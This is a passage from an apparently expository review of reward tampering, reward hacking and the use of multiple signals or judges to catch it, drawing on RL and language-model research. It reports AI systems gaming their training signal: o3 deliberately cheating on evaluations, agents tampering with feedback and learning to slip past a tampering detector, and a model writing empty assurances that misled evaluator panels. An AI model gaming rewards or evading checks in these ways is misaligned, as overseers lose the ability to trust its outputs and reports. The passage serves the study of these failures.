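Several results fit this account. Wu and Tang rewarded some models for high scores in training without giving them access to the tests, and these models rarely tampered once they had access. Phi kept working honestly on easier problems even though tampering would have earned full reward. The results from Çağatan and Zhao's text version of the boat race are even harder to reconcile with reward-seeking. Their larger trained models learned the first behavior that earned reward, stepping back and forth over one arrow, and settled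 on it. This earned an observed reward of about 22, when completing laps would have earned about 50.

One reply to Turner's argument is that some agents do plan for reward. Ring and Orseau's agents do so by definition, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar analysis by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne of an advanced agent that intervenes in how it receives its reward. Turner's argument doesn't apply to a system that predicts its own future reward and picks actions accordingly.

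Another reply is that training could teach a policy to think about reward because doing so increases reward on many tasks. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 post, argues that recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose. It cites tests by the evaluation organization METR, which found that OpenAI's model o3 tried to reward hack in 1 to 2 percent of its task attempts. In one, o3 described its approach as a "cheating route" in a code comment. Anthropic's experiment also supports this reply, since its model tampered in a setting where tampering had never earned it reward. But a model can know that it is cheating without having reward as its goal. It might be trying to pass the test or finish the task it was given.

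Wu and Tang compared their models' internal activity on pairs of sentences to find patterns associated with taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut pattern tracked tampering much more closely than the other two, and they conclude that the models mainly took an opportunity and did not strategize about the evaluator. However, their examples of shortcut thinking include sentences about maximizing a score that a metric rewards. A model that sought reward could activate the same pattern, so the measurement doesn't settle whether the models were seeking reward.

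Tampering can come to dominate a policy's behavior during training even if the policy does not seek reward, as with the tray that hid the table from the camera. The dispute affects which loopholes a designer has to worry about. On Turner's account, the main danger is tampering that the policy stumbles on during training, so blocking early successes may be enough. But a policy that had learned to seek reward could also tamper in a way it had never tried, as soon as it understood that it could.

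## When the blind spots differ and when they coincide

An agent that can alter one signal may find it harder to alter two at once, which is one reason to combine an environment-supplied reward with a self-generated signal. The general argument for combining them has three premises:

1. Each kind of signal is sometimes wrong.
2. The two kinds are wrong about different failures.
3. When only one of them is wrong, they disagree, and the disagreement exposes the error.

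If all three premises hold, an agent that must satisfy both signals should receive fewer undeserved rewards than one trained on either alone. Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. The second holds for only some failures, and the third leaves open how to tell which signal to believe.

### Which failures each signal misses

The entries below are deduced from how each signal works, not measured. They assume all the household robot's signals use the same sensors. The novelty bonus rewards prediction error, the surprise alarm comes from a world model that keeps learning, and agreement is between several networks that evaluate the same observations.

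| Failure | Task reward | Novelty bonus | Surprise alarm | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touch sensor stuck on "holding" | Wrong when the gripper is empty | Brief | On, then fades | Unanimous and wrong |
| Noisy distance sensor | Errors average out | Pays for noise | Stays on | Can be unanimous about a bad reading |
| Scale suddenly adds 200 grams | Wrong by 200 grams | Brief | On, then fades | Unanimous and wrong |
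| Scale drifts slowly | Increasingly wrong | Almost none | Off | Unanimous and wrong |
| Wheel slips | Wrong if it relies on wheel turns | Pays until the slip is predictable | On at first, if another sensor shows the position | Unanimous and wrong |
| Arm hides the last plate | May count the plate as cleared | None once familiar | Off | Often unanimous and wrong |
| Plate lies unseen under the table | Counts the plate as cleared | Almost none | Off | Unanimous and wrong |
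| Reward counts the floor as "clear" | Pays for plates on the floor | Pays for the first breakages | Off once breakages are familiar | Unanimous if all use the same rule |
| Curtain flutters | Unaffected | Pays indefinitely | Stays on, though nothing is broken | Mostly unaffected |
| Robot turns the camera to a bare wall | Reports a clear table | Brief | Off | Unanimous and wrong |

The second premise holds best when something changes suddenly. If the scale starts adding 200 grams, the reward is wrong from then on, but the alarm goes off for a while. If the error grows slowly, the world model adapts to it and no signal detects it.

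The plate under the table is a more basic problem. If the sensors give the same readings whether the plate is under the table or in the dishwasher, any signal calculated from those readings is also the same. More networks or a better world model can't help. A microphone or a count of the plates in the dishwasher might help, because either would provide new evidence.

When the robot turns its camera to the wall, its observations change a great deal, but the robot chose the movement and its world model can predict the result. The model can also predict a plate on the floor once the robot has dropped a few. Surprise measures only how unexpected an observation is, so it can miss both outcomes even though they are unwanted.

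Two separately trained rewards can also fail in the same way. Training on either Robometer or RoboReward made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, possibly because both reward models were built on Qwen3-VL. Luo and colleagues note that their tasks depend on telling objects apart by position or color, and that earlier studies had documented weaknesses in these skills among vision-language models.

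### What observed reward cannot settle

Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can be sure of doing well without some limit on reward corruption. They measure performance by regret, which is the true reward that the best policy for the environment would have earned minus the true reward the agent earned. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

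The proof gives each environment a mirror image in which good and bad trade places:

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s), and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

The corruption function reverses the exchange, so the observed reward stays the same:

C⁻_s(Ṙ⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s).

An agent therefore behaves identically in both environments. If it earns a true reward of G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image. Let M be the most that any policy could earn in the original and m the least. The most that any policy could earn in the mirror image is then t − m, and the agent's two regrets are

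M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the environment with the largest M − m gives the theorem.

Suppose a robot spends each of 100 steps either showering or baking, and observes a reward of 1 for both. In one environment, baking is worth 1 and showering is worth 0, but the shower corrupts the robot's sensor. In the other, showering is worth 1 and baking is worth 0, but the reading for baking is corrupt. If the robot bakes for 70 steps and showers for 30, its regret is 30 in the first environment and 70 in the second. Splitting its time evenly gives a regret of 50 in both, and no policy has a better worst case.

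A second signal doesn't automatically solve this, because it could be corrupt in a matching way. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar result for panels of judges, which can be reward models or language models that grade answers. Leaving aside fixed differences in how generous the judges are, judge j's score is the answer's quality plus an error:

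r_j = q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h).

The shared error h can be different for every answer, and we can't work it out from the scores alone. If three judges all give an answer 0.9, its quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.2 and all three may have overrated it by 0.7. Disagreement shows only the part of the error that differs between judges, so finding a shared error requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the judges can fail.

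### Judging a state from somewhere else

Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough alone. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states in which even an agent that treats reward only as evidence can do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its loss can reach 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1. This happens because in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is there. The robot never gets a reading about the shower from anywhere else, so it has nothing to check the shower's reading of 1 against.

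Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive a rating of another state. The robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. A sensor that gets wet in the bathroom can't affect the answer the robot receives in the kitchen.

Suppose at most q states corrupt the ratings received there, and all other states give correct ratings or none. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, it can get a rating either

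- from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or
- from more than 2q different states.

The safe state works because its ratings are always correct. Without one, the agent takes a majority vote. With 2q + 1 ratings, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are correct and agree. The agent must also be able to reach every state. In the proof, the agent explores at random, which gives a finite but enormous bound on the learning time. For 100 states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states, the bound is about 21 trillion steps.

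Some sources of feedback satisfy these conditions more easily than others. Watching a person act mostly reveals the value of states a few steps away, so the agent may have too few places from which to judge a given state. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. A supervisor in the laboratory can also rate situations that happened elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues conclude that agents with several sources of evidence are likely to be the safest.

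In a version of the theorem with only two sources, the robot asks in the kitchen and again in the hall whether the shower is useful, and at most one of those rooms distorts the answer. If both answers are "useless", the shower is useless, because otherwise both rooms would have to be corrupt. If the answers differ, the robot knows that one room is corrupt but not which, so it needs a third room or one it already trusts.

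Agreement between a task reward and a self-generated check confirms an outcome only if at most one of them can be wrong at a time. If both rely on the same camera, a single fault can make both wrong. When they disagree, the system can stop or ask for help, but it can't tell from the disagreement alone which one to follow.

### Testing decoupled feedback

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a training method based on a similar idea. At each step, the agent independently samples two actions from its policy. It carries out one, a supervisor rates the other, and training changes the probability of the rated action. Tampering can still inflate the rating, but that rating usually belongs to a different action.

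Suppose a policy works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives next. These are the average ratings:

| Method | Working | Tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate the action taken | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Rate a separate action | 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 | 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |

With separate actions, tampering raises both averages by the same 5 points, so the original preference for working remains. This is true whenever tampering adds the same amount to every rating, but not if it raises only the ratings of tampering itself.

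Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes each piece of feedback, and the agent can change it by pushing the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The approval methods had two versions, based on different learning algorithms.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
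| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward plus tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| True reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6 percent in the last row is probably accidental, since that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Decoupling brought one of the algorithms down to this level. But much of the improvement over ordinary reward was already there without decoupling, because the approval agents optimized only for the next rating and so had no reason to create chances to tamper.

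The tampering detector shows how a second signal can fail. In tests on data it hadn't trained on, it caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. But when Uesato and colleagues used it as a penalty during training, the new agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without being stopped in 46 percent of episodes. The same detector reduced tampering from 6 to 2 percent when the agent received the true reward directly and so had no reason to evade the detector.

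Most of these results are averages of only two runs. The approval came from a network trained on true rewards, so the experiment tested whether good ratings survive being sent through a channel the agent can alter, not whether people would give good ratings. The test platform also allows far fewer kinds of tampering than the real world, according to *REALab* (2020), the paper that describes it.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

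Suppose a camera score wrongly accepts a bad outcome with probability p₁ = 0.1 and a second check does so with probability p₂ = 0.2. If their errors have a correlation of φ, the probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the errors are independent, their correlation φ is 0, and the probability that both checks accept a bad outcome is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If φ is 0.5, the probability rises to 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08. At about 0.67, the highest correlation possible with these error rates, it reaches 0.1. The second check then adds no protection, because it accepts every bad outcome that the camera score accepts.

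If there were 1,000 different bad behaviors, the camera score alone would accept 100 of them. Adding the second check would leave 20 if the errors are independent and 80 if their correlation is 0.5. The policy needs to find only one accepted behavior for training to reinforce it. Trying the behaviors at random, it would find one after an average of 50 tries with independent errors and 12.5 with correlated errors, compared with 10 for the camera score alone. Since training can involve thousands of rollouts, even a second check with independent errors may delay this only briefly. It protects much better if the policy almost never produces the remaining 20 behaviors.

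Requiring both signals also rejects more good outcomes. If each check wrongly rejects 10 percent of them, independently, the pair rejects 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. The gap between the average rewards of good and bad outcomes, J, is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the camera score alone. For the pair, J is 0.79 with independent false positives and 0.73 with correlated ones. The second check therefore makes the average signal slightly weaker but leaves fewer loopholes.

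Searching less hard for the highest reward would also help. Everitt and colleagues analyze "quantilization", in which the agent picks at random among all options with high observed reward. If 200 good behaviors and 20 bad ones pass both checks, a random choice is bad 9 percent of the time, rising to 29 percent with 80 bad ones. Their formal guarantee requires high-reward states to be common and corrupt ones rare. For example, if at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the average loss is no more than about 6 percent of the maximum reward.

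### How independent are separate judges?

Software engineers have long tried to get independent errors by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that this method relies on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined 27 versions written at two universities. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than expected.

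Teams that don't copy one another can still write programs that tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose half of all inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while each program fails on 20 percent of the hard ones. Every program then fails 10 percent of the time overall. Even if two programs fail independently on the hard inputs, they fail together on 0.5 × 0.2² = 2 percent of all inputs, twice the 1 percent expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. *Modeling software design diversity* concludes that separate versions improve reliability, but that engineers have to measure how much their failures overlap, which is difficult.

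Language models that act as judges overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

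effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

Adding more judges with this correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of pairs, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

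Some of this overlap may come from difficult or ambiguous questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and that shared difficulty alone can raise agreement above a simple baseline. But when Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed about them, the grouping explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that difficulty explains little, and that models' errors become more similar as they improve.

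High correlations are especially hard to interpret in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures could explain this. But the paper measured error as the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Even two forecasters who always gave the correct probability would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because both would be wrong in the same direction whenever something unlikely happened.

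In training, how often two judges make the same mistake matters more than why they make it. If both accept a wrong answer, the policy earns the reward whether they share a flaw or the question is hard. The cause matters more when an engineer is choosing a third judge.

Newer and more accurate judges still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The three averaged 92 percent accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their three votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors with each other as different Gemini models did.

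Combining strong and weak models worked better by this measure. The average correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 percent against 68.0. Independent errors are useful, but a judge's errors can also be independent because it often makes mistakes that the other judges don't.

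### Training against several judges

Averaging reward models works well when their errors are unrelated. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, if the models are unbiased, the true reward achieved by training on their average approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the models share. If each model's error has a variance of 1, the average of four models with independent errors has an error variance of 0.25. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.625, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5.

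In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the models had been pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some kinds of hacking survived because all the models made similar errors.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether a panel of evaluators could prevent a collapse in accuracy that had occurred with a single evaluator. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school arithmetic problems by asking an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost as high as when it was trained with an answer key. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the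 model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the model's own evaluation with those of three fixed models from other families, so the reward combined a self-generated signal with outside ones. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The model found ways of writing that most evaluators accepted. Since none of the evaluators had access to the correct answer, the same confident tone could mislead them all.

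Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1 percent of the problems largely prevented the collapse, and showing it for 10 percent kept accuracy stable. These problems play a similar role to the safe state in the theorem by Everitt and colleagues. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few were enough. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 to the reward, while a drop from 0.9 to 0.001 subtracts about 6.8. One exposed wrong answer could therefore outweigh about 70 small gains from making answers more convincing to the evaluator.

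### Evidence about the channel and about the goal

Novelty and surprise provide no evidence about what the designer wants, even when they come from separate, perfect sensors. Suppose one owner wants the plates in the dishwasher and another wants them stacked on the floor. Two robots with the same history and camera images would compute the same novelty and surprise, though the same action is right in one house and wrong in the other. Reversing every true reward would leave both signals unchanged, as in the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem. The signals can still provide evidence about the channel, such as whether the scale has started behaving differently.

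Designers can put their goals into an agent's expectations, as Berseth and colleagues did with their Tetris layouts, but a goal supplied this way can be as badly specified as a reward.

Curiosity also often leads to success in video games, but that depends on how people design the games, and in a kitchen it can lead to broken plates.

The most convincing reply is that when the reward is specified correctly, evidence about the channel that delivers it can be enough to detect a false reading. A robot that had learned how its reward sensor behaves when dry would probably detect the sudden maximum in the shower as an anomaly. It could then leave the bathroom and ask for a rating elsewhere. Such evidence would not help the boat that circled the lagoon, because its score worked exactly as programmed.

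A language model trained on human writing has learned something about which answers are correct, so its confidence and the agreement among its answers can be evidence about the goal. Its majority answer may therefore be right even when an answer checker rejects it. Suppose all sixteen of a model's attempts give 0.5 and the checker rejects them. The checker may have failed to recognize that 0.5 equals the 1/2 in its key, or the model may have misread the question all sixteen times. Counting votes can't distinguish these cases, so a calculator is needed to convert the key's answer to a decimal and compare it with 0.5.

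## Adding a self-generated bonus to the task reward

The most common combination is a weighted sum of the task reward e_t and the novelty bonus i_t, e_t + β i_t. The bonus can help an agent reach the task reward, though it can't identify the right outcome itself. This is useful when the task reward is so rare that every early attempt scores 0, because training on that reward alone can't favor a robot that touched the door handle over one that stood still.

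### Rewards too rare to find

In *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks* (2023), Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with wheels for feet to open doors while balancing on its hind wheels and using its front legs as arms. The task reward was 1 for every step on which the door stood between about 86 and 120 degrees open, and 0 otherwise. The bonus came from RND, which rewards unfamiliar inputs. Its only inputs here were the angles and speeds of the door and its handle, and the robot's distance from the handle. A few other terms rewarded standing and gentle movement.

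The researchers also trained the robot to move a package from a table to a bin. They made ten runs per task with each reward, and counted a run as successful if the robot ended up completing the task in more than a quarter of its attempts:

| Reward | Push doors | Pull doors | Packages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward without a bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RND on everything the robot observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
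| Simple hand-designed rewards for progress | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| RND on chosen inputs, weight 100 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| RND on chosen inputs, weight 200 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| RND on chosen inputs, weight 300 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The robot learned to stand still when it had only the task reward. After a self-generated bonus was added, it played with the handle, then opened the door slightly, and then earned the task reward. The bonus shrank as the door became familiar. The physical robot later opened a push door more than 15 times in a row.

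The choice of inputs mattered as much as the bonus and gave the agent a good deal of knowledge about the task. The agent also trained in a simulator that supplied exact door angles, so no faulty sensor could create false novelty.

The same choice arises in newer work on robots that handle objects. According to *ContactExplorer* (2026), rewarding novel contact forces is unreliable for robot hands because forces can spike suddenly, while rewarding novel distances between hand and object may not lead the hand to touch the object. Its bonus instead depends on which fingers have touched which parts of the object. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026) adds a touch-based bonus to the task reward while training a small policy to steer a larger, fixed one. In separate experiments where the robot first explored without a task reward, a bonus based on touch alone worked slightly better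 for later picking up a single object, but adding vision kept the robot exploring several objects.

Sometimes an agent can find the reward without a self-generated bonus, but more slowly. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, trained simulated robots on 60 of 180 possible commands, such as "push red cube". Robots with curiosity carried out 85.1 percent of the untrained commands, compared with 41 percent for robots without it. After twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8 percent.

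### When the bonus is worth more than the task

Suppose a robot earns 1 for finishing a task after 20 steps, which ends the episode. With a discount of 0.99 per step, that reward is worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 at the start. Another policy ignores the task and collects a bonus of 0.1 on every step forever, which is worth

β × 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10β.

The second policy is better for any β above about 0.08. If the robot can also collect the bonus on its way to the goal, the first policy gains about 1.8β and the threshold rises to 0.1. In that case the threshold doesn't depend on the length of the task, because even a robot next to the goal must choose between a reward of 1 now and 10β in bonuses from continuing to explore.

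The blog post *Goal Hijacking* notes that this can happen even when the bonus works as intended, if the world contains enough new things to see. A large enough task reward or a bonus that runs out would prevent it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may pull the trained policy away from the best one, and describes bonus weights that shrink over time. A bonus is also harmless if doing the task is the best way to earn it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for a simple memory task in which getting further never reduces the total bonus. With suitable discounting, the best policies for that task are the same for every β.

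Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, demonstrated the problem on a small map. The agent earned 1 for each step at a spot near the top, while dots in a corridor at the bottom moved to new places every episode. The agent kept getting an RND bonus for seeing the dots, and agents trained with the bonus did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. Across 61 Atari video games, the chance that a run with the bonus would outscore a run without it was 0.49. The bonus helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, but hurt in James Bond.

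Bonuses based on the environment can draw an agent away from its task in the same way. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) used the simulated car in a valley, which loses a point per step until it reaches a flag on the hill. They added a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley to encourage the car to build momentum. The car learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the episode and stopped the bonus.

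### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. If the table robot's potential is 1 while it holds a plate up and 0 while the plate is down, lifting the plate earns 0.99 and putting it back costs 1. The cost comes a step later, so its discounted value is also 0.99, and the two cancel. The robot can no longer earn points by lifting the same plate all afternoon.

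The same thing happens over any sequence of N steps:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the task never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If it does end, the designer has to set the final potential to zero, since otherwise the robot could gain by choosing where to stop. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the bonus doesn't affect which policy is best.

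The bonus can still make learning faster. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as starting with better estimates of each action's value. Experience then corrects those estimates. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) uses such a bonus to train physical robots whose task reward is only 0 or 1. But according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid, most successful robot learning has relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee.

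### A corrupted best policy stays best

The proof holds for any task reward, including a false one. Suppose the household robot's sensor reads 0.6 per step while the robot bakes and falsely reads 1 per step while it is in the shower. With a discount of 0.99, baking forever is worth 60 and showering forever is worth about 100. The designer gives the kitchen a potential of 50 and the shower 0. For a robot that starts in the kitchen, this subtracts 50 from both totals, so showering still scores higher, at about 50 versus 10.

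Training may never reach the best policy, so a high potential in the kitchen could delay the discovery of the shower. But Wiewiora's result implies that the potential works like an optimistic first guess about the kitchen. Later readings, including the false ones, correct that guess.

A bonus of this form can't make the robot leave the shower for good, because that would require changing the best policy. A bonus that did so would have to be worth at least 40 more for baking than for showering. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, that same bonus would do harm in a house where the high reading for showering was correct.

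### Potentials for an agent that learns

A novelty bonus doesn't fit Ng and colleagues' original formula, because it depends on what the agent has already seen as well as where it is. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to bonuses that depend on the whole of training so far. In one version, the agent receives its bonuses as usual, and the last step of the episode subtracts their total, adjusted for discounting. In two small grid worlds, this kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

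Lidayan and colleagues object that the bonus for what an agent learns in one episode shouldn't vanish, because that knowledge is still useful in the next. Their potential φ(h) depends on the agent's full history h. They prove that if φ never falls and has an upper limit, the bonus eventually stops affecting which policy is best, to within any chosen margin. This is because φ can eventually barely rise any further, so no policy can gain much from it.

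For the car in the valley, Lidayan and colleagues used a potential based on the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, slightly smoothed. Unlike a potential based on the car's current position, this one didn't penalize rolling back down, and the car learned to reach the flag sooner than without a bonus. In another test, an agent had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward. A potential that counted the different levers it had tried led it to try more of them and then settle on the right one. When the agent instead got a bonus for varied behavior, it kept switching between that lever and others. Lidayan and colleagues also describe how to rebuild a prediction-error bonus so that an agent can't keep collecting it forever by watching a noisy television.

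These guarantees again concern the task reward as the agent observes it. Forbes and colleagues say they focus mainly on tasks whose reward is precisely known.

### Putting the task reward first

Chen and colleagues take a different approach, which is to allow any bonus but limit how much task reward the agent may give up for it. Let J_E(π) be the total task reward that policy π can expect and J_I(π) its total bonus. The aim is to

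maximize J_E(π) + J_I(π), subject to J_E(π) = the highest J_E any policy can achieve.

Nobody knows that highest value in advance, so the method trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The first policy trains on (1 + α) times the task reward plus the bonus, and α changes according to

α ← α − η [J_E(policy with bonus) − J_E(policy without)],

where η is a step size. If the policy with the bonus earns 6 and the other earns 10, the difference is −4, and with η = 0.1, α rises by 0.4. The task then counts for more. If the bonus helps the first policy earn more task reward than the second, α falls and the bonus gains influence.

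On the small map, α fell until the agent had found the task reward, and later rose. Across the 61 games, a run with this method had a 0.65 chance of outscoring a run without a bonus, and a 0.59 chance of outscoring one that reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule. The gains were less consistent when the method used a different curiosity bonus.

If the task reward is false, this method forces the robot to follow it. If the robot earns 60 by baking while the comparison policy earns 100 by showering, the difference is −40, so α keeps rising until the robot goes back to the shower. A potential-based bonus only leaves the false reward uncorrected, but the constraint would also suppress any bonus that led the robot away from it.

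### Novelty in language models

Language models can also receive no reward, for example when every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong. *CDE* (2025) adds two bonuses to the verified reward, one for answers to which the model assigned low probability and one for disagreement among several estimates of the expected reward. Scores on the AIME mathematics competition rose by about 3 points.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, got worse results from adding a bonus directly. They applied RND to the internal activity of small language models. When every answer could earn the bonus, training became unstable, because a model could increase its reward with what they call "novel garbage". They then restricted the bonus to answers that the verifier accepted:

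reward = correctness + λ × novelty × [1 if accepted, otherwise 0] + length penalty.

The correctness reward is +1 or −1, and the penalty is at most 1, so every accepted answer outranks every rejected one. But mathematics scores were lower than without the bonus, and scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions fell below those of the untrained model. The drops were modest. Punjwani and Goldblum attribute them to the narrow reward, since a model trained only on mathematics loses no reward when it forgets other things, and so training doesn't repair the damage.

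They train two models. An "explorer" receives the exploration bonus, and a "student" learns from up to 500 of the explorer's shortest correct answers, then trains with correctness as its only reward. The student did better than a model trained without any bonus, even when that model trained for four times as many steps. It also kept its general abilities.

However, the same verifier filters the explorer's answers for the student, so the student can see wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Restricting the bonus to accepted answers can even reward these errors more than correct answers. With λ = 0.5, a correct answer with a novelty of 0.1 earns 1.05, while an accepted wrong answer with a novelty of 0.8 earns 1.40.

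### Certainty added to a verified reward

Adding certainty to a verified reward ought to be safer than training on certainty alone, because answers still have to pass an outside check. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Know When to Explore*, reward certainty on easy problems, to strengthen methods that work, and penalize it on hard ones, to encourage new attempts. By default, a problem counts as hard if more than 40 percent of the model's answers fail. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B on four mathematics benchmarks:

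| Use of certainty | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45.9% |
| Always rewarded | 45.4% |
| Penalized above 40% failures | 46.9% |
| Penalized above 60% failures | 46.3% |
| Penalized above 80% failures | 47.6% |
| Always penalized | 46.7% |

The gains are small and don't vary smoothly with the threshold, so some of the differences are probably noise. Always rewarding certainty gave no benefit.

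Li and colleagues found that the model could inflate the certainty signal by producing extreme probabilities, so they rescaled the signal to lie between 0 and 1 within each group of answers. They also noticed the model writing Python code in its solutions, which they considered another form of reward hacking, and gave every solution with executable code a reward of 0. If the designer cares only about the final answer, that rule creates false negatives, because correct answers also get 0 when the solution contains code.

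Even a small, bounded bonus can have a large effect when the verifier gives every answer in a group the same score, because the bonus is then the only source of differences in reward. Suppose four answers all fail, and their certainty penalties are 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is only about 0.019, so the least certain answer gets an advantage of about +1.07, although it is wrong.

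*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) added a bonus for certainty to the task reward of simulated household robots that had already been trained on demonstrations. Completing the task had a weight of 10, and certainty had a weight of 0.1. The bonus raised success from 65.2 to 69.2 percent on fetching objects, and from 79.7 to 89.7 percent on finding objects by their use, such as something to sit on. Training also reached its best result sooner. But performance collapsed when the weight on certainty was too large.

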